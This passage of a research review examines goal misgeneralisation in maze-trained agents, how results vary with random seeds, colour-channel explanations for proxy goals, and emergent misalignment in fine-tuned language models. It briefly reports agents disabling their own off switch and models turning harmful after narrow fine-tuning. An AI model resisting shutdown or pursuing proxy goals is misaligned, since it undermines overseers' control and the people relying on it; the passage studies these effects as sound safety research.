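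Results can also vary between seeds because training has not settled. Langlois and Everitt ran each algorithm 15 times in a second environment, where agents could disable their own off switch. Individual runs of one algorithm switched back and forth between strategies. The researchers think a late change in that algorithm's average behaviour probably came from unstable training, because they kept the learning rate fixed, whereas the proof requires the size of the adjustments to shrink. In a maze study, testing each agent at several late stages of training would help detect this problem. An agent that was still switching would change its preference between stages, whereas one that had settled on a proxy goal would keep it.

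The three-state task and the maze differ in size, algorithm and type of test, so comparing them cannot establish which difference matters most. The comparison does suggest that behaviour is likely to vary between seeds in situations where the training reward did not favour one behaviour over another.

### Earlier retraining of image and language models

Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered it infeasible to repeat their experiment on the most advanced AI models. Other teams have retrained smaller image and language models, mostly to study accuracy or bias. Their results cannot show how often goals vary between seeds, but they indicate whether the underlying problem occurs outside mazes.

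Besides the 50 image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random starting weights for the final stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test (p = 0.007). For example, two models assigned similarly reliable probabilities to images from the four camera types used in training, but their reliability differed markedly on the new type.

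D'Amour and colleagues also studied BERT, a Google language model that is pretrained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. They pretrained the model five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times per task, which gave them 100 models for each task. They measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation matched the actual share of women in those occupations.

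When the models judged how similar two sentences are, their test scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. When they worked out what a pronoun refers to, their accuracy ranged from 0.960 to 0.965 and the correlation from 0.26 to 0.51. A model's score on either task was a weak indicator of how much it relied on gender. The pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both affected that reliance. A maze study could use a similar design to separate the effects of starting weights and training levels.

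Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, increased the number of pretraining runs to 25. Each run had new starting weights and a new order of training examples, and took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. On a pronoun test, accuracy was 62.6 ± 1.2 per cent, while the correlation between the models' gender bias and employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from a small classifier trained on top of each BERT model, but a large part came from the pretraining seed.

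The team also used the 25 runs to test a remedy, continuing to pretrain each model on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but the treated models still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the untreated range. Comparing one treated model with one untreated model from a different seed could therefore have made the remedy appear to worsen the bias. The team avoided this by comparing each model with its own treated version.

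Sellam and colleagues then compared this remedy with pretraining on the altered text from the beginning, which gave a slightly lower average correlation. The difference looked convincing when the calculation allowed only for variation between seeds (p = 0.005), but not when it also allowed for the limited number of occupations in the test (p = 0.13). So many training runs do not make up for a narrow set of test items, and the same applies to a hundred maze agents that are all tested on a single pair of objects.

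A later study, *PolyPythias* (2025), found less variation. It extended a family of language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes and examined their performance, internal representations and weight changes during training. It concluded that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. This is compatible with the results for BERT, whose accuracy was also stable even though its reliance on gender varied.

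### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in recent language models

Recent studies have found that the seed sometimes changes only the strength of an effect and sometimes changes its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times in each setting. Fine-tuning always made the models substantially more harmful, but the amount varied. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Some of the variation came from randomness in how the models generated answers.

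*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports more consistent results from five fine-tuning runs of GPT-2. The researchers altered the training text to strengthen or weaken a grammatical preference, and the model's preference moved in the predicted direction with every seed. Agreement between seeds is unsurprising here because the training text bore directly on the measured behaviour.

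Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found an effect that changed direction. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. To test whether the decision depended on the reasoning's content, they either kept only the first half of the text or replaced it with neutral filler. If the content matters, keeping half should preserve more of the original decisions than using filler does. They call this difference the dependence gap.

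| Training reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions, with a bonus for depending on the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Each of these six results was statistically significant. A team that had trained only with the second seed could have reported that rewarding correct decisions makes the gap negative, with a p-value of 0.0015. A team that had used only the third seed could have reported the opposite, with an even lower p-value. Each p-value describes only one trained model, so Mendi and Bent treat the training run as the unit of evidence when they compare rewards.

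The pattern also fits the idea of underspecification. A reward for correct decisions does not depend on whether the model uses the content of its reasoning, and under that reward the direction varied across seeds, whereas it was the same for all seeds under the reward with the bonus. But with only three seeds per reward, this difference could easily be due to chance. The bonus also did not distinguish reliance on the reasoning's content from reliance on having some text there.

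Averaging over seeds can hide a split between them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, at many model sizes, models independently trained to do addition formed two clusters, one that generalised well to problems of a different length and one that generalised poorly. The average over all runs could suggest mediocre generalisation that few of the models showed. The average preference in the green-line test would be misleading in the same way if some agents sought the line and others sought the gem.

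### Seeds and emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations. As with goal misgeneralisation, the unwanted behaviour appears in situations that training did not cover, but describing it does not require attributing a goal to the model.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model rated how aligned the completions were from 0 to 10. A positive difference in ratings means the copy trained on insecure code was less aligned. The difference was significant with both seeds for two models, with only one seed for three, and with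 neither seed for the other seven. The table gives the results for the five affected models and the training step, out of 40, of the last checkpoint saved before misalignment became detectable.

| Model | Difference, seed 100 | Difference, seed 200 | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
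| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 32 |

In all three mixed results, both seeds moved the model in the same direction. This weakens the evidence of disagreement, since the seed may have changed only the strength of the effect. Two seeds are also too few to predict what a third would do.

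Schreiber and Goldstein recommend preventing misalignment by stopping training before it appears, but when it appears can depend on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first run would have stopped the second run too late.

The seed sometimes changed whether a model learned the task before or after it became less truthful. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B mastered 93 per cent of the coding task before it became measurably less truthful, so stopping training early would work well. With the other, its truthfulness declined before it had made any measurable progress on the task, and stopping early would be useless.

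Variation between runs can be hard to produce. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one fine-tuning task towards other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong example of a run that fitted the training data equally well but was better aligned. They varied the schedule rather than the seed, but the result suggests that misalignment in their set-up was not just bad luck that another run would avoid.

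Runs can also appear to disagree because their training data differs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Two teams that prepare their data slightly differently could therefore get different results, even if each team's own results were consistent across seeds.

Software changes can have a similar effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a result that could not be reproduced because software it depended on had changed. The guide recommends recording the version of every component and checking those versions before blaming the seed. It also describes retracting an earlier claim that rested on a single seed, where the remedy was to run more seeds.

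## Changing how the objects are drawn

Retraining with new seeds shows how much a result depends on chance, but every run uses the same pictures. If the pictures favour one object, new seeds will reproduce that bias. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the pictures in the original yellow-line experiment and found that the line and the gem differed in more than colour and shape.

### Objects that disappeared

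The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In a maze of 25 × 25 cells, each cell is then 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. When visible, the objects covered one to four pixels.

In many of the tests behind Langosco and colleagues' figure of 89 per cent, the agent may therefore have had no visible line to choose. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent with no preference goes to the only visible object if there is just one, and otherwise reaches each object first half the time. With the gem visible in 80 per cent of levels and the line in 50 per cent, this agent reaches the gem first in 50 + (80 − 50)/2 = 65 per cent of levels. An agent that always favours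 the line would still reach the gem first in 40 to 50 per cent, and one that always favours the gem would do so in 80 to 90 per cent, depending on how often both objects disappear together.

On these figures, a score of 89 per cent still indicates a strong preference for the gem, because an agent with no preference would be very unlikely to score so far above 65 per cent by chance in 102 tests. The 65 per cent estimate is crude, because the visibility rates come from only 100 levels and mazes in which the gem blocks the way to the line would raise all of these scores.

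The fault is a bigger problem for the interpretation. Shrinking the picture left the line and the gem covering two pixels each, with almost the same outline, so the agent may have followed colour because it had little chance to learn about shape. If so, the result is weak evidence of which feature networks favour when both are clear.

The line also disappeared during training, when the agent still had to reach it to earn reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine for these levels, such as following the left wall, which would make it collect whichever object it met first. Agents can search without a visible goal. When the team tested agents in the simplified maze with a black line and a black gem on a black background, some needed only 38 steps on average versus 96 for random movement, though the team does not know how these agents did it.

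Smaller faults in the drawings probably had the opposite effect. The gem was a slightly different shade of yellow from the line used in training, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it. Both faults would make an agent seeking the exact yellow from training less likely to choose the gem over the red line.

The simplified maze removed all these differences. Its cells are almost 13 pixels wide, so the line and the gem are both recognisable in the agent's input, yet the first agent trained there still preferred the gem. The disappearing objects therefore make the original measurement less reliable, but they cannot be the only cause of the preference.

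### Yellow in three colour channels

The tests with green and blue lines cast doubt on a simple preference for colour. An agent that only sought yellow should have treated the red, green and blue lines alike, but many agents preferred the green line to the yellow gem and none preferred the blue line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to the colour channels. On a scale from 0 to 255, pure yellow has red, green and blue values of (255, 255, 0), and black has (0, 0, 0). A yellow line on a black background therefore stands out equally in the red and green channels and is invisible in the blue one. During training, an agent can find every yellow line by using the red channel alone, the green channel alone or both, and it earns the same reward whichever it uses.

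The methods lead to different choices once the line changes colour. The table gives the expected choice between each line and a yellow gem on a black background.

| Line shown with the yellow gem | Pixel values of the line | Agent relying on the red channel | Agent relying on the green channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (255, 0, 0) | Detects both objects, so shape decides | Detects only the gem and chooses it |
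| Green | (0, 255, 0) | Detects only the gem and chooses it | Detects both objects, so shape decides |
| Blue | (0, 0, 255) | Detects only the gem and chooses it | Detects only the gem and chooses it |

In the green channel, the green line has exactly the same values as the yellow line from training, and the gem is equally bright but has a different outline. An agent that relies on this channel should have no preference if it has learned to look for any bright patch, but should choose the green line if it has learned to look for a bright diagonal line.

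Many agents chose the green line, so the channel explanation also needs some preference for shape. The channel determines which objects the agent can detect, and the agent can then choose between them by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for shape comes from the arbitrary choice of channel. More accurately, the choice of channel determines whether a preference for shape has any effect.

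An agent that adds the red and green channels together should choose the yellow gem in all three tests, unless shape strongly affects its choice. The gem would give it a total of 510, compared with 255 for a red or green line.

The agents' choices with the blue line fit the table, but some agents also became less capable, which does not fit. If the only problem were that these agents failed to detect the line, they should have gone to the gem as efficiently as usual, so the line must have affected them in some other way.

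### Background textures

Red and green are symmetric in the table, but the first 100 agents chose a green line over the gem much more often than they chose a red line over it. Those agents had trained on textured backgrounds, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the textures were biased towards certain colours. An object is harder to detect in a colour channel where the background is bright.

An invented example shows how this could favour the green channel. Suppose a typical patch of background has the RGB values (180, 90, 60). A yellow line differs from it by 75 in the red channel, 165 in the green and 60 in the blue, where the line is darker than the background. The difference is largest in the green channel, so most training runs might produce agents that rely on it. Those agents would choose the gem over a red line but might choose a green line over the gem, which is the pattern the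 team observed.

To test this explanation, the team trained and tested 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines became much more similar. When given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if some relied on one channel, some on the other, and some on both. A grey background also removed the difference in results between red and green lines, although many more agents lost capability.

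The difference disappeared with two different plain backgrounds, which is good evidence that the textures caused it. The textures might have influenced which channel agents learned to use, or they might have hidden the red line during the test. Testing the texture-trained agents on black backgrounds, and the black-trained agents on textures, would help separate these two explanations.

Some asymmetry remained even on a black background. Agents that preferred the red line to the green one lost some capability, while those that preferred the green line did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the colours of the maze walls, or even of the mouse, caused this difference.

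Backgrounds can also affect agents much more severely. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained agents with PPO in a side-scrolling game where they could change the picture without changing the task, using ten seeds for each comparison. When agents trained on a black background were tested on a purple one, their success rate fell by 92 per cent and the distance they covered by 60 per cent. These figures use each run's best result from any point in training, so they show the agents at their best. By contrast, agents trained on three background images did just as well on a new image.

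Those agents lost capability, whereas many of the maze agents stayed capable but changed which object they chose. An experimenter who alters a background therefore has to measure both capability and object choice.

### How well the channel explains individual agents

If the channel explanation is correct, an agent's choice in one test should help predict its choice in another. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it should choose a green line or a yellow gem over the red line. An agent that relies on the red channel should choose the red line over the green one, and its choice between the red line and the gem should depend on shape.

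Ramanauskas and Şimşek used linear regression across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds to predict how strongly an agent prefers the gem to the red line from how strongly it prefers the green line to the red line. The regression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. They considered the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they had expected.

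Chance differences in the test levels can explain very little of the remaining 44 per cent, because each agent faced 1,000 levels. Differences in how much shape affects the agents' choices could explain more. Two agents might both rely on the red channel, but one might consistently choose the red line while the other had no preference between the line and the gem.

Agent-8894 is harder to explain. It preferred the green line to the red line, which suggests that it relied on the green channel, but it also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel could not have detected the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that Agent-8894 had learned about both shape and colour, and that it had a preference for green but a stronger preference for lines.

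Another weakness of the regression is that both tests include the red line. An agent that avoids red lines for any reason, perhaps because it treats them as walls, would score highly in both tests. Some of the correlation could therefore come from how agents react to the red line alone.

Comparing tests that pair the gem with a red line and tests that pair it with a green line would avoid this problem. An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the gem more often when the line is red, and one that relies on the red channel should choose it more often when the line is green. Across agents, the two gem preferences should therefore be negatively correlated. A general preference for gems would produce a positive correlation, so a negative one would be stronger evidence for the channel explanation.

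A more direct test would set one channel of the picture to zero and check whether the agent can still find a yellow line. This would show which channel the agent needs without making it choose between unfamiliar objects.

### The agents trained on a red line

Agents trained on a red line on a black background split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. This split is the strongest evidence against a simple channel explanation, because the training line has the values (255, 0, 0) and only the red channel distinguishes it from the background.

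In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the line from training, and the red gem is equally bright but has a different shape. An agent that used only the red channel should have chosen the line, or had no preference if it ignored shape.

One possible explanation is that an agent can learn to find a red line without learning to ignore the green channel. A network's first layer multiplies the three colour channels by separate weights and adds the results. Below are three simple ways to detect the goal, where R and G are the red and green values of a pixel.

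| What the agent responds to | Red line in training | Red gem in the test | Yellow line in the test | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 255 | 255 | 255 | Shape decides |
| R − G | 255 | 255 | 0 | Red gem |
| R + G | 255 | 255 | 510 | Yellow line |

All three respond identically to the red line in training, so finding the line gives the agent no reason to learn one over another. The random seed could then affect which one it learns, because the seed sets the network's starting weights. The goal appears in only one channel, but training does not fully determine how the agent responds to the others.

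Real networks have many layers, and the agent may learn something about green from the walls and the mouse, which also appear in the training pictures. For example, if walls are bright in the green channel, an agent might learn to treat green as an obstacle. If the explanation is right, the agents that chose the red gem over the yellow line should also avoid green lines most strongly. Researchers could check this with the existing agents.

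Even this would not explain Agent-1983, which was also trained on a red line but slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. It also capably pursued a blue line when the alternative was a green line. A blue line contains no red, so the agent must have responded to the line's shape, the blue channel or some combination of the two, although neither blue nor green objects had ever earned it a reward.

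The 512 agents trained on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, also provide evidence against agents simply picking one channel. If each agent had picked a single channel at random, about a third would have relied on blue. Those agents could not have detected a yellow line and should have chosen a white gem over it. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred the white gem while remaining highly capable. Either most of the agents combined channels, or training rarely led to reliance on blue alone.

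### Is a channel preference a colour preference?

An agent that relies on the green channel has a colour preference in the sense that it uses pixel values that depend on an object's colour, but it does not prefer yellow specifically. Pure yellow, green, cyan and white all have the value 255 in the green channel, so an agent using that channel alone cannot tell them apart.

A network could learn to detect yellow more specifically by computing R + G − B, where B is the blue value. This gives 510 for yellow, 255 for red, green or white, and −255 for blue. An agent that used this rule would prefer a yellow gem to a white one, while an agent that used only the green channel would treat them alike. Training did little to favour the more specific rule, because the maze agents never had to choose between a yellow object and one of another colour.

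The distinction matters for predicting what the agent will do next, even though going to a yellow gem is a failure either way for a designer who wants the agent to reach lines. An observer who concludes that the agent prefers yellow will wrongly expect it to ignore a green line, and one who concludes from the green-line test alone that it prefers shape will wrongly expect it to choose a red line.

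The evidence only partly supports Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation that agents detect the goal through a specific, arbitrarily chosen channel. The regression and the experiments with different backgrounds show that channels have a large effect. However, the results for agents trained on red and white lines suggest that many agents combine several channels, and the green-line test suggests that shape matters too. The original finding that agents prefer colour to shape holds for a red line and a yellow gem, but not in general.

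An experiment in a different maze confirms that encoding can influence which goal an agent learns. In one environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach a dish. The cheese and dish are together in most training levels and apart in a few. The agent receives grids of ones and zeros instead of a colour picture. One grid marks the position of the cheese, and the researchers varied how many identical grids marked the dish.

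When each object had its own grid, agents were fairly likely to learn to seek the cheese even when very few training levels separated it from the dish. Adding copies of the dish grid made agents trained in the ordinary way much more likely to seek the dish, although the copies added no information and didn't change the reward. A yellow gem has a similar advantage over a red line because the gem is bright in two colour channels and the line in only one.

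### What vision networks prefer

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had initially expected agents to favour colour over shape, because an agent receives colour directly as numbers but has to learn to recognise a shape from the arrangement of many pixels. They cite *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which found that image classifiers favour colour over shape.

Scimeca and colleagues used 64 × 64 pictures of simple shapes on a black background. In training, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the correct label equally well. For example, every object with the first label might be red, square and small. The team tested the classifiers on objects with mismatched features, such as a red object with another label's shape. Three kinds of network all relied mainly on colour, and the result was stable across ten sets of starting weights.

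To explain this, the team estimated how complex each feature was by finding the smallest network that could learn to classify by it. That network had about 1,200 adjustable weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even a network with 273,000 weights failed to learn to classify by orientation. Simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one.

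The maze agents varied much more between seeds, perhaps because the tasks differed. The classifiers had to distinguish three colours. If the colours are pure, each channel can separate them into only two groups, so a classifier that relies on colour has to use at least two channels. The maze agents only had to find one yellow object, and could use either the red or the green channel to do so. Simplicity could favour colour over shape in both tasks, but it would not favour the red channel over the green.

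A newer theory leads to the same conclusion. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The description's length is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example caused by the rule's errors. Suppose a shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a colour rule but saves 0.01 bits per example. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to 100,000 examples, and the shape rule does after that.

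The team tested this with coloured handwritten digits, where a digit's shape determined the label more reliably than its colour. As the theory predicts, networks moved from simple features to more complex ones as the amount of data grew. In the yellow-line maze, colour and shape identify the goal equally well, so by this theory no amount of extra training would favour the shape rule. The theory covers learning from labelled examples, and applying it to agents that learn from reward is an extrapolation.

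Results from more realistic pictures are evidence against a general preference for colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one feature at a time from photographs and measured how accurately networks still classified them. A standard network kept 92 per cent of its original accuracy on greyscale photographs, but only 28 per cent when the researchers cut each photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. In most of the medical image sets they tested, however, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy. The features a network relies on therefore depend partly on which ones are useful in its training data. Brown and Young also found that shape usually outweighed colour for maze agents when each goal's colour occupied at most one channel.

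Burgert and colleagues also criticise tests that force a network to choose between two features, including a well-known experiment whose pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The textures in those pictures still contained colour and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object. More generally, a network can favour one feature in such a test because that feature is more conspicuous, even if the network relies more on the other in ordinary pictures.

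The choice between a red line and a yellow gem has the same limitation. Showing a trained agent one object at a time would avoid it. If an agent trained on yellow lines reached a lone white line quickly but wandered past a lone yellow gem, it would be relying on shape. If it found the gem quickly and wandered past a blue line, it would be relying on the red or green channel.

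## Testing saved agents in thousands of mazes

The experiments with lines and gems tested which of two objects an agent prefers. The corner maze has only one object, the cheese, and the agent either goes to it or heads for the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this choice in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They used networks that Langosco and colleagues had already trained, so they did not have to train any themselves and could run one saved agent through thousands of mazes.

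### Fifteen networks and their training regions

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, which Mini and colleagues number from n = 1 to n = 15. Network n learned in mazes where the cheese lay on a random free square within the top right n × n squares. When n = 1, the cheese was always in the top right corner, as in the original fixed-corner experiment. Each network has about 3.5 million weights.

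Langosco and colleagues plotted the agents' average reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, for training regions of size 1 to 16. The reward rises as the region grows, but the agents keep using location as a proxy until the region is quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner is an imperfect proxy once the cheese moves. A mouse that always went straight to the corner would often miss cheese elsewhere in a 5 × 5 region.

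An n × n region also covers more of a small maze than of a large one. The mazes have odd widths from 3 to 25 squares, so a 15 × 15 region covers the whole maze in seven of the twelve sizes, and a 5 × 5 region does so in two. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, reports in the discussion below Grietzer and Turner's *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023) that even the n = 15 network sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

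Mini and colleagues mostly studied the n = 5 network, which reached the cheese in nearly every training episode and so cannot have ignored it. Grietzer and Turner point out that in training, the routes to the cheese and to the corner almost always split inside the 5 × 5 region. A mouse could therefore do very well by heading for the top right and looking for cheese only when it got close. Training gave it little information about what to do with cheese elsewhere.

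### The decision square

A maze reveals whether the mouse prefers the cheese or the top right corner only if the mouse has to choose between them. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, and exactly one route connects any two squares. The *decision square* is the square where the route to the cheese splits off from the route to the top right corner. If the cheese lies on the route to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and a mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese anyway.

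Mini and colleagues picked 10,000 mazes at random and recorded one episode of the n = 5 network in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares, because they wanted to test behaviour outside the training situation. This left 5,239 mazes.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, with a chance error of only about 1.2 percentage points either way because there were so many episodes. The paper presents this network as a case of goal misgeneralisation, yet it achieved the intended goal in most of the mazes that tested this.

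The network does sometimes misgeneralise. In an earlier online post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) show a maze in which the mouse gets to three squares from the cheese, then turns away and goes to the top right corner. But Langosco and colleagues' definition also requires low reward in the test, and an agent that succeeds 71.4 per cent of the time earns an average of 7.1 out of 10. Whether that is low enough is a matter of judgement. The definition fits the network's behaviour in some kinds of maze much better than its behaviour overall.

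In some of the other 28.6 per cent of episodes, the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The team recorded only whether it got the cheese, so the figure combines corner-seeking with any loss of capability. Loss of capability probably accounts for a small part of the figure, because *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), an independent study of the same saved agent, reports that the mouse got stuck in unexpected places only very rarely.

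The rule for discarding mazes also affects the result. If the agent got the cheese in all 4,761 discarded mazes, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be 85 per cent.

### Predicting the choice from the layout

Mini and colleagues then tried to predict from the layout of a maze whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which gives each measurement of the maze a weight, adds up the weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. They fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the mazes and checked the predictions on the rest.

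They started with 11 measurements, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right corner. Some were path lengths in steps, and others were straight-line distances across the picture, ignoring walls. Many of these rise and fall together, which can make individual weights meaningless or even reverse their sign. The team therefore repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three distances whose weights never changed sign:

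- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

All three weights were negative, so the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was short. The table shows how well different combinations predicted the outcome.

| Distances used in the prediction | Accuracy |
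|---|---|
| None (always predict that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps and in a straight line | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and steps to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight line to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Using all three distances reduces the share of wrong predictions from 28.6 to 17.6 per cent. Predictions from the layout could not be perfect, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random and the team recorded only one episode per maze.

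The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to collect cheese near the corner. In the other, the cheese is further from the corner, and the mouse does not make even a two-square detour.

The effect of the number of steps to the cheese is also well supported, because the team tested it by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. This test measured the probability of the first move, so it avoids a possible flaw in the regression. A mouse that acts partly at random has more chances to go wrong on a long path, which would lower its success rate even if its preference stayed the same.

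The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese matters is weaker. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse is more likely to pursue cheese that looks close in the picture, even when the path length is held fixed. If so, the mouse is not simply comparing fixed values for the cheese and the corner, each discounted for delay, because delay depends only on the number of steps. But path length and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy by only 0.7 points.

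Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 episodes, and this time dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Their other results held up. They described the evidence for this effect as weak, and Turner wrote that he would no longer have made it a headline result. The paper, which came out six months later, still features it prominently. Its appendix also gives the weight in the six-distance regression as +0.523, while Grietzer and Turner's table gives −0.523. The negative value is probably correct, since the paper states that this weight never changed sign.

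After reanalysis, Grietzer and Turner also dismissed an earlier finding as a statistical artefact. Turner and colleagues had originally used four distances, and the fourth implied that the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner, the opposite of what they had expected.

### The result depends on the test mazes

If the mouse's choice depends on the maze's layout, so does any overall rate of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose an agent reaches the cheese in 95 per cent of mazes where the cheese is near the corner and 45 per cent of mazes where it is far from the corner. Two teams each test this agent in 1,000 mazes.

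| Test set | Cheese reached when near | Cheese reached when far | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 near, 200 far | 760 | 90 | 85% |
| 200 near, 800 far | 190 | 360 | 55% |

The first team would report that the agent misses the cheese 15 per cent of the time, and the second would report 45 per cent. Chance error in each figure is only about 2 or 3 percentage points, so the results would appear to contradict each other even though both teams tested the same network. If the teams had trained their own agents, they might wrongly attribute the difference to the random seed.

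The real n = 5 network's success rate varies at least this much. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports a test on 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares, all with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 40 per cent of them, compared with 71.4 per cent in Mini and colleagues' sample. In mazes of 25 × 25 squares with the cheese in the same corner, the success rate was "extremely low".

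Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, so when the game generates the test mazes, the mix of maze sizes partly determines how often the cheese is far away. A rate measured in generated mazes therefore describes the agent's behaviour in that particular mix of mazes.

A map of success by cheese position is more informative than a single success rate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes such maps for a rebuilt version of the corner maze. The researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions and recorded the average reward at each. Some agents had "blind spots", cheese positions where they did badly. However, the maps cover only the first of eight training seeds, so they don't show whether retraining would put the blind spots in the same places.

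### The other networks

Mini and colleagues ran the three-distance regression on the 13 networks from n = 3 to n = 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The n = 5 network is included again. The table shows how many weights had each sign.

| Distance | Negative | Zero | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 9 | 3 | 1 |

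The regression method sets a distance's weight to zero when that distance adds too little to the prediction. The first two effects therefore appeared in all 13 separately trained networks. The third was again the least reliable.

The team left out the n = 1 and n = 2 networks because they did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, so there was no choice to predict. These two networks are the clearest cases of goal misgeneralisation in the set. Networks with n = 3 or higher sometimes pursued distant cheese and sometimes did not.

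The sizes of the weights varied considerably. The weight for steps to the cheese was −0.276 at n = 4 and −1.606 at n = 6. The n = 5 network appears in both analyses, so it gives a rough idea of how much of this variation could be sampling error. Its weight for steps was −0.348 with about 550 mazes and −0.577 with the full sample. The gap between n = 4 and n = 6 is much larger, but it could come from the different training regions, the different seeds or an unusually unrepresentative sample of mazes. Mini and colleagues advise against relying on the sizes of the weights.

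### Evidence from inside the network

The mouse's behaviour suggests that one network can contain both a cheese-seeking and a corner-seeking tendency. Mini and colleagues looked for signs of the cheese-seeking tendency inside the n = 5 network. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers from the picture. Researchers also call these grids channels, but they are different from the picture's red, green and blue channels.

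The team inspected the grids and found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels influence the mouse, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 grids with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases across 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

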